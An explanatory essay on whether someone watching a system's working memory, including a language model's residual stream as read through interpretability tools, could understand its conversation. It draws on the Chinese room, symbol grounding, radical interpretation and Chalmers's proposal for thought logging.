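# Could an observer who watches a system's working memory understand its conversation?

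## The observer, the display and the question

Philosophers of mind have long asked how much anyone could learn about a thinking thing by looking inside it. In one version of the question, a system, either a person or a machine, converses in a language that an observer does not know. The observer has no dictionary and nobody to ask, but does have a running record of the system's working memory, meaning whatever the system holds ready for use at each moment. Beside each state, the record gives the words that came in before it and the words that went out after it. The record can be as long as one likes. The question is whether the observer would eventually understand what the conversation is about, or would only get better at describing which states follow which.

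The case is best left unattributed and treated as a variant of some well-known thought experiments. *The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes several of them. Gottfried Leibniz imagined a machine that thinks and feels, enlarged until a visitor could walk around inside it as in a mill. The visitor would see parts pushing on one another but nothing that explained a perception. In "The Game", a story that Anatoly Mickevich published in 1961 under the name Dneprov, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to their neighbours for four hours. The next day they learn that together they translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. In John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980, a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rule book. In all three, the people are inside the system and find no thought or meaning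 there.

A closer relative is the "cerebroscope", an imaginary device that reads all the activity in a brain. Fallon (2013), in *Good News from Neurology*, implants one in a London pedestrian who often has to dodge buses. Suppose that the sight of a looming bus always goes with brain state X, and her getting out of its way with brain state Y. The most the device could report, Fallon argues, is that Y tends to come after X. That X has to do with buses is a fact about the woman's dealings with the world, and the device has no access to it, even if it has been running since her birth. But then Fallon's device has no camera on the street. It records brain states alone, whereas the observer of a conversation gets inputs and outputs as well, so his conclusion does not carry over without further argument. (The inputs and outputs are words in an unknown language, admittedly, which is a good deal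 less than a view of the bus.)

How closely somebody watches may matter too. In *Searle's Inside Man*, the blogger zinbiel distinguishes glancing at parts of a mechanism, watching every line of a program scroll past, stepping through it line by line, and carrying out each line oneself, as Searle's man does. zinbiel suspects that carrying out the steps can be worse than watching, because it uses up attention and slows everything down until patterns disappear, much as someone who parses every sentence of a novel may lose track of the plot. The observer of working memory has some advantage over Searle's man, because the observer only watches and can do so at full speed.

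### Working memory in people and machines

People use working memory to keep a phone number in mind while they look for a pen. In conversation, it holds the beginning of a long sentence until the end arrives, or the person that "she" refers to. Most estimates of its capacity in people are three or four items (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). What a person knows about trains or Finnish verbs is in long-term memory and enters working memory only when something calls it up. Much of what a brain does, such as adjusting posture, never needs to enter working memory.

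This makes the observer's view narrower than a cerebroscope's. If somebody is thinking about a train, the record includes that thought while it lasts, but not the years of reading timetables and waiting on platforms that gave her the idea of a train, unless she recalls them.

Large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, have something fairly close to human working memory, though no machine matches it exactly. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes how this part of a model works. A model processes text in small pieces called tokens, usually words or parts of words, and passes them through a long series of layers. At each position in the text it keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, which works as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. In the early layers, the list encodes little more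 than the current token. In the middle layers it carries intermediate results, and by the last layer the model's prediction of the next token can be read directly from it.

The raw numbers in the residual stream would mean nothing to most onlookers, so Gurnee and colleagues built the Jacobian lens. For a given layer, they calculate how a small change in the numbers would shift the model's tendency to produce each token, now or later in the text, and average this over a thousand sample prompts. The lens can then turn a particular state into a ranked list of the words that the state, on average, makes the model more likely to say. The J-space is their name for the part of the model's activity that a few of these words at a time can capture.

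Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to a "global workspace", which one theory of the brain describes as a hub that takes in selected information and broadcasts it to many specialised processors. The blogger izaktait, in *Working Memory or Global Workspace*, thinks "working memory" is the better name. Within one processing cycle, a standard model passes information only forward from layer to layer, so it has no hub that sends anything back. It can, however, hold information while the layers work on it, even if that information never reaches the output. Gurnee and colleagues themselves say they are not claiming that the model has the full architecture the brain theory describes. The observer only needs a description of what the system does, and "working memory" fits that description well.

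The sizes match less well. The J-space can hold about 25 active concepts, but Dehaene and colleagues warn that many may be redundant, with several words describing facets of one scene. They cite further analyses that find about six coherent ideas at a time.

### Representation, content and reference

A representation is something that stands for something else, as a fuel gauge stands for the level in a tank. Its content is what it represents as being so, such as that the tank is a quarter full. Its reference is its relation to the thing it is about, which here is the tank in this particular car. If the gauges in two cars of the same model have their needles at the same mark, they in a sense have the same content but refer to different tanks. A thought can also have content when there is nothing for it to refer to. A child can wonder something definite about Harry Potter, such as whether he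 will pass his exams, even though he doesn't exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives thoughts about the real Manhattan and the fictional Harry Potter as examples of "intentionality", the philosopher's term for being about something.

Representations can be wrong, as when a fuel gauge with a stuck needle shows a full tank that is actually empty. The observer's record at first contains only regularities between a state and the inputs before it or the outputs after it. Suppose state 4417 appears after a certain word ninety-nine times in a hundred. The count shows that the hundredth case is an exception, but not whether the system made a mistake. To call it a mistake, the observer needs some idea of what the state is supposed to represent, which counting alone doesn't provide. Much of the dispute is about whether the observer can work that out, and with what help.

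### Three forms of the display

The answer depends heavily on the form of the "record", which this report has so far left vague. The "display" is whatever the observer sees. A raw display contains only codes or numbers. A raw display with links also includes the inputs and outputs. A labelled display pairs each state with a word or sentence that is supposed to express it.

In this example, the observer reads English but not Finnish. A traveller asks the system, "Onko juna jo lähtenyt?" and the system replies, "Ei, se on myöhässä." The codes below are invented, but the three columns give a fair idea of the difference.

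| Moment | Raw display | Raw display with links | Labelled display |
|---|---|---|---|
| After "juna" | 4417 | 4417 usually follows inputs with "juna" | train |
| After "lähtenyt" | 4417, 0926 | 0926 usually follows inputs with "lähtenyt" or "lähti" | train, departure |
| Just before the reply | 4417, 3308 | 3308 usually precedes outputs with "myöhässä" | train, late |

The observer can learn little from the bare codes except that 4417 persists through the whole exchange, which might be a sign of its topic. With the links, the observer can also guess which words will come out when 3308 appears, and can see that "lähtenyt" and "lähti" go with the same state. The observer may then suspect that they are forms of one verb, which they are, sooner than from the text alone. But the observer still can't tell from the column that the exchange is about a train.

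With the labels, the observer gets the gist at once. The traveller asked whether the train had left, and the system answered that no, it was late. But the labels do not fully establish the answer, because "train, departure, late" could also describe a train that left ten minutes late.

A more serious worry is where the labels came from. If "train, departure, late" were replaced with "cow, sale, cheap", the display would read just as smoothly, and an observer with nothing else to go on could not tell which labels were right. Somebody, or some procedure, has already interpreted the codes, so the observer's understanding depends partly on that interpretation. The observer must also understand the language of the labels. If they were in Finnish, an observer who didn't read Finnish would learn only which words go with which codes, without knowing what either means.

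The lens of Gurnee and colleagues produces a labelled display of a real system, but the display can mislead an observer about the conversation. When they asked a model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to "Count to five and introspect deeply," it counted to five. Meanwhile, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", words in neither the request nor the reply, along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". An observer who had only these labels would correctly infer that something was under way and nearing its end, but might wrongly expect a reply about consciousness. The contents of a system's working memory can differ from what it is saying, so even an observer who read that memory perfectly would still have to work out part of the conversation.

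The display with links is the hard case, and most of the philosophical argument is about it. *Two Black Boxes* (Dennett, 1992) uses a fable to illustrate how little an observer may learn from a complete record. A wire joins two boxes. Pressing button *a* on the first box makes a red light flash on the second, and pressing button *b* makes a green light flash. Each press sends a string of 10,000 bits down the wire, and the same string is almost never sent twice. Scientists open both boxes, find a computer in each, and easily trace every step from button to light. When they tamper with a string, a third light, amber, almost always comes on. But they cannot tell which light a new string will cause without running it through the second box or working through the program by hand.

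The builders then explain the boxes. The strings are English sentences in ASCII, the standard code for text. When someone presses *a*, the first box sends a sentence that counts as true in its database, and when someone presses *b*, it sends one that counts as false. The second box checks each sentence against its own database. Amber means that the string is not a proper sentence. With this explanation, anybody can write a red string, such as "Whales don't fly". Dennett concludes that no description in terms of bits alone could replace the builders' explanation in a compact, explanatory way.

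Dennett's fable gives reasons both for and against thinking the observer could understand the conversation. His scientists can see every state and every link, yet they miss the point. But they miss it because Dennett stipulates that they do. ASCII is a simple code, and a competent codebreaker might well have cracked it. The scientists also presumably read English, so they could have understood the text once they decoded it. An observer who recovered the Finnish sentence from the codes would still need to know Finnish.

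### Three questions that are easily confused

This set-up raises three questions: whether the system understands what it is saying, whether the observer understands how the system works, and whether the observer understands the conversation. Answering one does not by itself answer the others.

A person can understand either a system's workings or its conversation without understanding the other. Alan Turing wrote a chess program for a "paper machine", a person who carries out the instructions by hand. This person has every rule of the program but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, need not know that the strings of symbols are chess moves, or even that there is a game. Conversely, a Finn on the platform who overhears the exchange about the train follows it without knowing what is going on inside either party.

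Whether the system itself understands the conversation is a separate question from whether an observer could. zinbiel illustrates this by giving the Chinese room a second slot, for questions in English. Asked in Chinese whether it knows what the discussion has been about, the room replies that of course it does. Asked the same question in English, the man inside says he had a suspicion that this was some sort of language program. His ignorance is evidence about him, not about the room as a whole. Many of Searle's critics accept that the man understands no Chinese but hold that the whole system does, or that running the program creates a further mind that does. Nor does the observer's success prove that the system understands, since passengers can understand a recorded station announcement even though the recording understands nothing.

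Whether a system understands and whether an observer could understand its conversation are related questions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer the internal computations of language models, and Beckmann and Queloz (2025) see in such work a new kind of evidence on whether the models understand. The rest of this discussion is about the observer's understanding of the conversation, which would still be in question even if everybody agreed about what the system understands.

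On one view, close to Searle's, the observer would be able to describe the system's states very well but would have no idea what anyone is talking about. Others hold that a good enough interpreter would come to understand the conversation by looking for the reading on which the system's states and words make most sense together. Externalists think that content depends partly on a system's surroundings or history, and so that an observer cannot find out what the conversation is about by looking inside the system. Another view is that several incompatible readings might fit every state, input and output equally well, in which case there may be no single right one. Some of the disagreement is about what "understanding a conversation" should mean, since an observer might match every expression with another and still be unable to say that one of them means that the train is late.

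## The view that the observer gains only a description of states

Someone who thinks the observer will never understand the conversation can still accept that the observer will learn a great deal. After watching enough hours of Finnish conversation, the observer could know thousands of links like the one between 4417 and "juna", and might predict the system's next word fairly well. On this view, this knowledge is all about states and strings of letters. A longer record would add more links, but the observer could never learn from them that anybody is talking about a train.

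The oldest argument of this kind is in section 17 of Leibniz's *Monadology*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes in full. Leibniz first asserts that shapes and motions cannot explain perception. He then imagines a thinking machine the size of a mill, where a visitor would find only parts working on one another. From this he concludes that perception must belong to a simple substance, meaning something without parts, and not to a machine. The encyclopedia adds that a visitor to an enlarged brain would at best see squirts of neurotransmitter.

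Leibniz wants to know why there is any perception in the mill at all, which is more than the observer needs to know. A visitor who does not know how cogs could produce hearing might still notice that one lever drops whenever somebody outside rings a bell, and infer that the lever is related to the bell. Leibniz's visitor cannot notice this, because he sees only the inside of the machine and has nothing linking it to events outside. His failure is therefore weak evidence about an observer who also has the inputs and outputs.

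### Searle's room

The man in Searle's Chinese room has much more than the inputs and outputs. *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) replies to the claim that programs written by Roger Schank's group at Yale understood stories. In one of the stories, a customer orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether the customer ate the hamburger, a program of this kind can answer that he didn't, even though the story doesn't include that detail.

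Searle, who reads no Chinese, imagines doing the program's work himself in a locked room. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. A third batch comes with more rules, which tell him what symbols to hand back. Without telling him, the people outside call the three batches a script (background information about restaurants, in Schank's case), a story and some questions, and they call what he hands back answers. With practice his answers become as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't know that the story is about a hamburger.

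Searle argues against the claim that running the right program is enough for understanding, but his argument might extend to the observer. The man in the room sees every input and output, as the observer does, and he also has the entire program, which the observer doesn't. If he can't work out from all this that a story is about hamburgers, an observer with less information is unlikely to work out that a conversation is about trains.

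In the systems reply, Searle's critics argue that the man in the Chinese room is only one part of a larger system that includes the ledger of rules, the stores of Chinese symbols and a lot of scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. The scratch paper is the room's working memory because it holds the intermediate results, so an observer who watches the room's working memory would be reading the scratch paper.

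Searle answers by having the man memorize the rules and the stored symbols and do all the calculations in his head. He can then work outdoors. The whole system is now in him, including each intermediate state as it occurs, and he still understands no Chinese.

Some defenders of the systems reply say that the man now contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese, and that the Chinese one understands. Searle responds that the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". The observer's record contains links of the same kind, such as that 4417 follows "juna". If Searle is right, the observer could collect a million of these links without learning what any of them is about.

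On Searle's account, more detailed states would not help either. Some of his critics proposed simulating the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaces the neurons with water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The man in his thought experiment follows a rule book to open and close valves until the Chinese answers come out. He knows which valves are open at every moment but knows no Chinese. An observer with a perfect brain scanner might likewise know the state of every neuron without understanding the conversation.

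The robot reply is closer to what an observer might ask for. The reply is that the symbols may mean nothing to the man because they have no connection with the world, so the computer should be put inside a robot with a television camera and limbs. Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) says, in summary, that the added sense organs supply "just more Chinese". So an observer who complained that the record held only words, and asked for camera data too, would get another column of codes.

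This answer seems weaker for an observer than for Searle's man. Searle stipulates that the man doesn't know where the symbols come from, and the rules give him no reason to wonder. But camera data have a structure of their own. A million brightness values in a row look like noise until somebody arranges them in lines of the right length, and then they are a photograph. An observer trying to make sense of the record might well try this, and could then see that a certain word tends to turn up alongside pictures of hamburgers. (If the camera scrambled its signals as thoroughly as a good cipher does, the observer would be stuck, so a lot depends on the coding.)

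### Harnad's dictionary

Searle relies heavily on readers finding it obvious that the man understands nothing. The psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) offers more of an explanation in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*. Someone who had to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in other Chinese words would never find out what any of them meant. The entry for "zebra" would consist of the characters for "horse" and "stripes", and looking those up would only lead to more characters. Grounding is the connection of symbols to things through perception, action or experience, and Harnad claims that adding more symbols can never provide it.

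The display with links is a sort of two-column dictionary. It explains codes by the Finnish words around them and the Finnish words, if at all, by the codes they go with. An observer who knows neither the system's code nor Finnish can go back and forth between the columns indefinitely without learning what either means. In the terms used here, the observer has a translation between the two but no interpretation of either.

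Harnad thinks that two abilities get people off this merry-go-round. The first is discrimination, or judging whether two things are the same and how much they differ. He proposes that the mind does this using copies of the shapes that things cast on the senses. The second is identification, such as reliably calling a horse a horse and not a mule or a donkey. Copies aren't enough for identification, because horses cast endlessly many shapes that blend into those of other animals. The mind must therefore pick out the features that separate horses from everything they might be confused with. Once "horse" and "stripes" are grounded in such features, a person can learn "zebra" from the dictionary after all.

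The observer therefore wouldn't need separate help with every word. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) treats a dictionary as a network in which words point to the words that define them. If the reader already knows enough of the defining words, the regress of definitions stops, and the paper examines how large that starting vocabulary has to be. An observer of Finnish might gain more from a modest vocabulary learned from another source than from another year of the record.

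*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad criticises only AI systems built from explicit symbols and rules, whereas Searle also criticises neural networks, and that Harnad thinks the problem he raises can be solved. This difference matters more for the machine than for the observer, because an observer who receives a network's internal states as codes still has only codes, even if those states have some grounding in the network.

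People have deciphered ancient languages and secret codes from little more than the texts, which is an obvious difficulty for Harnad. He replies that codebreakers already have a first language and knowledge of the world. In a note, he adds that they also use word frequencies and guesses about what an ancient culture or an enemy government is likely to write about. He therefore considers it difficult to learn Chinese from the dictionary as a second language, but he thinks it is impossible to learn it that way as a first language, even with the whole of Chinese literature available.

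The observer on the Finnish platform reads English and has presumably caught a train before. The observer is therefore in the position of the codebreakers, whose task Harnad calls difficult but does not call impossible. His argument supports the limited claim that the record can't supply meaning by itself, so the observer must draw on knowledge from elsewhere to understand it. It doesn't show that such an observer could learn only a description of the system's states. The task would be hopeless for an observer with no language and no experience of the world, though such an observer might not be able to observe anything.

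### From the operator to the observer

Searle's argument remains, and it too is narrower than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out in two premises:

- If "strong AI" is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything running it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
- Searle could run the program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.

Strong AI is therefore false. The word "thereby" matters because the argument requires only that following the rules is not enough to produce understanding. It would still hold if the man learned Chinese in some other way, such as by studying the symbols in the evenings.

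Searle sometimes goes further. He writes that memorising the program won't teach the man Chinese, and *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* attributes to the argument the claim that he "has no chance of learning Chinese". But the thought experiment can't establish this, because the man never tries to learn. He identifies each symbol by its shape, finds the rule and copies out the symbols it specifies. A theory of what the symbols mean would make him no better at the job and would probably slow him down. Searle supposes that the same people also hand the man stories and questions in English. If some of these resembled the Chinese stories, an inquisitive man could begin to match them up.

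The observer, by contrast, has no rules to follow and can only compare exchanges and states. Seeing that "ei" often opens a reply, the observer might guess that it means "no", predict what should follow it in later exchanges, and drop the guess if the predictions fail. The observer might also look for a matching "yes", which could be hard to find because Finns often say yes by repeating the verb of the question. The states would help, since two replies with different wording might go with the same state. Whether or not these guesses succeed, the observer is making guesses about meaning, which Searle's man never does.

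A defender of Searle could reply that the word "no" comes from the observer's English and that nothing in the record corresponds to it. Searle says that the information in the Chinese symbols is "solely in the eyes of the programmers and the interpreters". He adds that interpreters could also treat what goes into and out of his stomach as information. If the same were true of the record, the observer would have nothing to discover, and the guess about "ei" would be neither right nor wrong.

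But the conversation, unlike a stomach, has a meaning, at least on the traveller's side. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* reports an objection that the symbols in the room are Chinese writing, so they have a meaning whether or not the man knows it. Searle answers that this meaning is "observer relative", existing only in the minds of people such as the Chinese speakers outside, and that he is asking whether the system has any meaning of its own. This may be a good answer about the system, but Searle has conceded the main point for the observer, that there is a meaning to find out. The traveller meant something by "juna" and other Finns know what it was, so the observer's guess about the word can be right or wrong even if the system means nothing by its reply.

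So the fact that Searle's man doesn't understand the conversation does not by itself show that the observer wouldn't. The argument is right that the observer has less information than he does, but the observer uses it for a different purpose. Searle's man only follows rules, so his ignorance is poor evidence about what someone could work out by studying the results.

### Looking at the wrong level

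Another objection is that the people in these stories look too closely. A visitor among the cogs of a flour mill would also see only parts pushing on parts, and would miss what the mill was for unless he followed the grain from the hopper to the sack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that several of Searle's critics have said something similar about the Chinese room. Margaret Boden argues that understanding English is a property of people, not brains, so it is a category mistake to look for it in a man doing the work of part of a brain. John Haugeland argues that the man merely implements a mind, and that his own ignorance is irrelevant to what that mind understands. David Cole imagines that each of his neurons is conscious and thinks only in Chinese. The neurons would find it hard to believe that together they produced somebody who understands English.

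According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul and Patricia Churchland argue that in a system more like a brain, the man in Searle's Chinese room would be one of very many workers, each doing a small part of the processing, so nobody should expect him to understand the whole. In reply, Searle imagines a gymnasium full of English speakers, each following a separate set of instructions. He says that none of them understands Chinese, and neither does the group as a whole.

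Searle's more general answer is to imagine that the man has memorised everything, so that he contains the whole system. Harnad has defended Searle against the systems reply, and the physicist Roger Penrose also takes Searle's side. Penrose expands the gymnasium to the size of India and finds it implausible that an understanding could accompany the calculation without affecting the mind of anyone who carries it out. Cole and Ned Block disagree with Searle, arguing that even the man who memorises the rules doesn't become the system. He would be more like a case of multiple personality, in which one person speaks only English and the other only Chinese.

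Most of this dispute is about whether the system understands. For the observer, the question is whether stepping back would reveal anything beyond a tidier description, and memorising the rules doesn't settle that. Someone could memorise the position of every house in a city and never notice that the streets form a grid. Searle's man has memorised all the rules but still applies them one at a time, so he could miss a larger pattern in the same way.

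The observer can look for larger patterns, and has a better starting point than Leibniz's visitor because working-memory states are already well above the level of cogs and synapses. The observer might find that a certain group of states tends to appear whenever 4417 does. A defender of the view will answer that these are still patterns among codes, and that nobody can infer from a larger pattern that the states are about trains. The critic's best reply is probably that some patterns are hard to state without mentioning what the states are about, as with the strings in Dennett's two boxes. But Dennett's scientists learned what the strings were about from the builders, not by looking for larger patterns.

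### Kaernbach's experiment

Nearly all the evidence so far consists of philosophers' intuitions about imaginary people. In 2005, Christian Kaernbach tried something like the Chinese room with real people. Instead of Chinese, he used the arithmetic of a finite field, a number system that has a limited set of numbers but still allows addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. One example is a clock face numbered 0 to 4, where counting past 4 leads back to 0, so 3 plus 4 makes 2.

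Kaernbach replaced the numbers with letters in the problems, the rules and the answers. If the letters *a* to *e* stood for 0 to 4, for example, participants would learn that *d* and *e* together give *c*, without learning that this was a sum. They worked from a table of rules at first but had memorized the rules by the end, like Searle's man after he leaves the room. Participants who had no information about what the letters stood for mastered the rules but reported no knowledge of their meaning.

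Kaernbach also wanted to test the virtual mind reply, the suggestion that running the program creates a further mind that understands. The participants' reports could hardly reveal such a mind, which is presumably why he turned to the pattern of their reaction times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the results as negative.

Kaernbach's experiment supports the point Searle most needed, that people can carry out a set of rules well from memory without noticing what the symbols mean. It is much weaker evidence about an observer, because the participants were operators. Their task was to produce the right letter, and like Searle's man, they were not asked to form a theory about the symbols.

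An observer who tried to interpret the letters might do quite well, at least in the five-number example. They could tell which of the two operations is multiplication because one letter, combined with any other, always gives itself, as zero does. The letter that leaves the others unchanged under multiplication must be one. Adding one to itself gives two, adding one again gives three, and repeating this identifies the remaining letter. The observer could do all this from the table alone, without being told that it had anything to do with arithmetic.

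This would be codebreaking of the kind Harnad describes, since it works only for an observer who already knows some arithmetic. Numbers are also an unusually easy case, because a number is arguably little more than its relations to other numbers, and the table contains all of those relations. A train is related to many things besides other Finnish words, including rails, platforms and passengers. An observer who decoded Kaernbach's letters might therefore still be unable to work out that "juna" means "train" without some idea of who was talking, and where.

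## The view that a good interpreter would come to understand

Anyone standing on the Finnish platform would know who was talking and where, and could see whether there was a train. Donald Davidson thought that roughly this kind of evidence would let somebody learn a language from scratch. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), he imagines an interpreter with no dictionary and no bilingual friend. Gross writes in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics* that Davidson wanted to know what knowledge would enable somebody to understand a speaker, and what evidence could support that knowledge without assuming any meanings from the start.

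### Davidson's interpreter

In Davidson's example, Kurt says "Es regnet", and the interpreter needs grounds for thinking that he said it was raining. Kurt's beliefs and intentions can't serve as evidence, because the interpreter doesn't know them yet, so Davidson starts with the sentences that Kurt holds true and the circumstances in which he does so. An interpreter can often tell from a nod or a confident tone that somebody holds a sentence true, without knowing what it means. If Kurt and his neighbours hold "Es regnet" true when it is raining nearby, and not otherwise, that is some evidence that the sentence is about rain.

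Whether Kurt holds a sentence true depends both on what it means and on what he believes. He would also say "Es regnet" in the rain if the sentence meant that it was snowing and he had mistaken the rain for snow. Davidson's solution is the principle of charity, under which the interpreter assumes that Kurt is mostly right and works out the meanings on that assumption. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides the principle into coherence and correspondence. Coherence means finding Kurt largely consistent, and correspondence means taking him to respond to the same features of the world as the interpreter would. The interpreter can still conclude that Kurt is sometimes mistaken, such as when he takes the spray from a garden sprinkler for rain.

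The interpreter ends up with a theory of truth for Kurt's language. The theory has a finite list of entries for words and rules for combining them, from which the interpreter can derive the conditions under which any sentence is true. For instance, "Es regnet" is true when spoken if and only if it is raining near the speaker at the time. Because of these rules, evidence about one sentence bears on many others. A guess about "nicht" based on "Es regnet nicht" also has to work in "Es schneit nicht". If it does, the interpreter can understand negative sentences that nobody has uttered before.

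The observer of the Finnish conversation, however, can't see the weather or the track, so assuming that the speakers are right about whether the train is there doesn't help much. The observer can still use coherence, for example by rejecting a reading on which the system asserts something and denies it a moment later. The working-memory states might also show whether the system holds a sentence true or is only repeating it, which Davidson's interpreter has to judge from behaviour.

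Davidson is interested in what would justify an interpretation, and he allows people to arrive at one however they like. *Davidson's philosophy of language of the field linguist* gives the example of a linguist who guesses that a new language is related to a familiar one. An observer who knew Estonian would have a similar head start with Finnish. But the guess would still need support, and on Davidson's account much of it comes from what is happening around the speakers.

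### Lewis and the facts about Karl

David Lewis gave his interpreter far more to work with. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl. This includes how he moves, what light and sound reach him, what every particle in his body is doing, his whole physical history, and what he would have done in other circumstances. From these facts we have to work out what Karl believes, what he wants and what his sentences mean. (Karl speaks pig Latin, so he shouts "Ionlay!" when he sees a lion.)

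A solution has to satisfy six principles, at least approximately. Lewis regards them as common sense about people, put in order:

- Charity: Karl believes and wants roughly what we would in his place, given his evidence and upbringing.
- Rationalization: Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for the way he behaves.
- Truthfulness: Karl tries to say "Ionlay!" only when there is a lion, expects the same of others, and believes there is a lion when he hears them say it.
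- Generativity: a finite and preferably simple set of rules gives the truth conditions of all Karl's sentences.
- Manifestation: unless Karl has a reason to deceive or keep a secret, what he is disposed to say expresses what he believes.
- The Triangle Principle: Karl's beliefs and desires are the same whether we express them in his language or in ours.

Lewis prefers to work out Karl's attitudes before his language. Suppose that Karl runs onto the Finnish platform five minutes after the train was due to leave, looks at the clock and the empty track, speaks to a guard, and then sits down on a bench. Someone who had seen what Karl saw would probably fear that the train had gone, and someone who was sure it had gone would have no reason to wait. Charity and Rationalization therefore suggest that Karl wants to catch the train and now thinks it is still coming.

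Lewis turns to the guard's words, "se on myöhässä", only at this point. By Truthfulness, they should mean something that Karl came to believe when he heard them, such as that the train is late. By Generativity, "myöhässä" should contribute the same meaning to sentences about buses and dinner guests. The Triangle Principle then gives Karl's belief in his own words. If he repeats the news to another passenger, he does what Manifestation would lead us to expect.

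An observer with only the transcript and the states would never see Karl sit down. This is a serious loss, because what people do without speaking can show what they believe. Lewis complains that Davidson's method makes too little use of such behaviour. He suspects that Davidson's problem, taken by itself, may have many solutions, even if all the physical facts together come close to determining one. The observer is worse off in this respect than Davidson's interpreter, who at least sees what is happening around the speakers.

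The observer does have the states, which are among Lewis's physical facts. But the six principles hardly cover what goes on inside Karl's head. They connect his attitudes and meanings with what reaches his senses, what he does, and what he would say. Inner states have a larger part in Lewis (1983), *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, where he wants a scheme that pairs physical states with attitudes and works best overall for everybody of Karl's kind. An observer who had such a scheme could read the display as one reads a fuel gauge, but finding the scheme takes all the other evidence.

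In the postscripts, Lewis also gives a reason to study more than one system. He considers a model of pocket calculator in which a certain hardware state stores the number 6099241494 in register 17. One calculator leaves the factory faulty, so the state doesn't play its usual part there. Someone who studied only that calculator would have no reason to connect the state with the number. Lewis thinks the state still stores the number, because of what it does in calculators of that model generally. If he is right, the observer should collect records from several systems of the same make, in case 4417 behaves oddly in the one on display.

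Lewis asks "how do the facts determine these facts?", and he imagines a person who knows everything about Karl only to make the question vivid. He is clear that he isn't describing a practical method. If Lewis is right, the conversation has a meaning to discover, and an interpreter's guess about it can be right or wrong. But somebody with a partial record might not be able to discover it, and the philosopher Piers Rawling thinks many interpretations would satisfy charity and fit the behaviour equally well.

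### Dennett's surgeons, Martians and boxes

Daniel Dennett, who told the fable of the two black boxes, is usually classed with Davidson and Lewis, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* covers all three. To take Dennett's "intentional stance" is to predict what something will do by supposing that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. Several of his stories are about what people miss when they know a mechanism thoroughly but never take this stance.

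In *Brain Writing and Mind Reading* (1975), Dennett supposes that the brain stores beliefs as something like written sentences, and that surgeons have learned to write them. They give Tom, an only child, the sentence "I have an older brother living in Cleveland." When a friend asks Tom whether he has any siblings, he says he has an older brother living in Cleveland, and the friend asks for the brother's name. Tom may then wonder what he has been saying and take it all back. Or he may insist that he is an only child and has an older brother in Cleveland. Dennett argues that the surgeons have not given Tom the belief in either case. To do that, they would also have to write in many other beliefs that fit with it.

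An observer of Tom's brain would see the new state appear just before he mentioned Cleveland, and might well put it down as a belief about a brother. Only by following the state through the rest of the conversation could the observer find out that this was a mistake. In the same way, 4417 doesn't come to mean "train" merely by turning up after "juna". It also has to be connected in the right ways with states for tickets, platforms and being late. This is fairly good news for the observer, because connections between states are exactly what a long record contains. (Dennett may be asking for too much coherence. People with delusions seem to believe things that clash with a great deal else they know.)

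Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) describes Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors and predict every movement of his finger as he dials and every vibration of his vocal cords. But he could have used other words or another telephone, or a different broker could have placed the order, and the effect on the market would have been the same. Dennett says Martians who didn't see this would be missing a pattern that is really there.

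He then imagines a Martian and a human competing to make predictions. They hear Mrs Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen, ask whether her husband is coming home early and bringing the boss to dinner, and tell him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating the movements of a vast number of particles. The human's success with so little information looks like magic to the Martian.

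An observer who only ever described states would be like one of the Martians, but much slower. If the observer recorded "se on myöhässä" and some other way of saying that the train is late as unrelated strings, each would need its own set of predictions. The states help here, because 3308 might come before both. The observer could then group the two sentences without knowing what either was about, and would have part of the pattern that the Martians missed. But the observer still couldn't predict the car's arrival. The human can, because the human understands English and knows about husbands, bosses and dinner. The story therefore shows how useful understanding is, but not how anyone could acquire it from a record.

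The two black boxes have a similar moral. Like Dennett's scientists, an observer who looked only at states could explain each output correctly but have no general account of why the system gives the replies it does. This is a good reason for the observer to try out readings in which the states are about something, even though the record doesn't supply any.

### Chalmers's thought log

Nobody will ever have the complete record of Karl that Lewis imagines, but researchers can record every number in a language model. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) therefore treats something like Lewis's problem as a practical one. He proposes "thought logging", in which a second system would keep a running list of an AI system's attitudes, such as its goals and judgements.

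Chalmers's sample log for a chess program contains the goal of winning, a judgement with 0.8 confidence that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. A log for the Finnish exchange might include the judgement that the train is late and the goal of telling the traveller so. This is much more informative than the labels "train, departure, late", which don't show whether the train has gone. In another of Chalmers's examples, a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even a complete sentence doesn't show whether the system wants the thing to happen, expects it, or is only supposing it.

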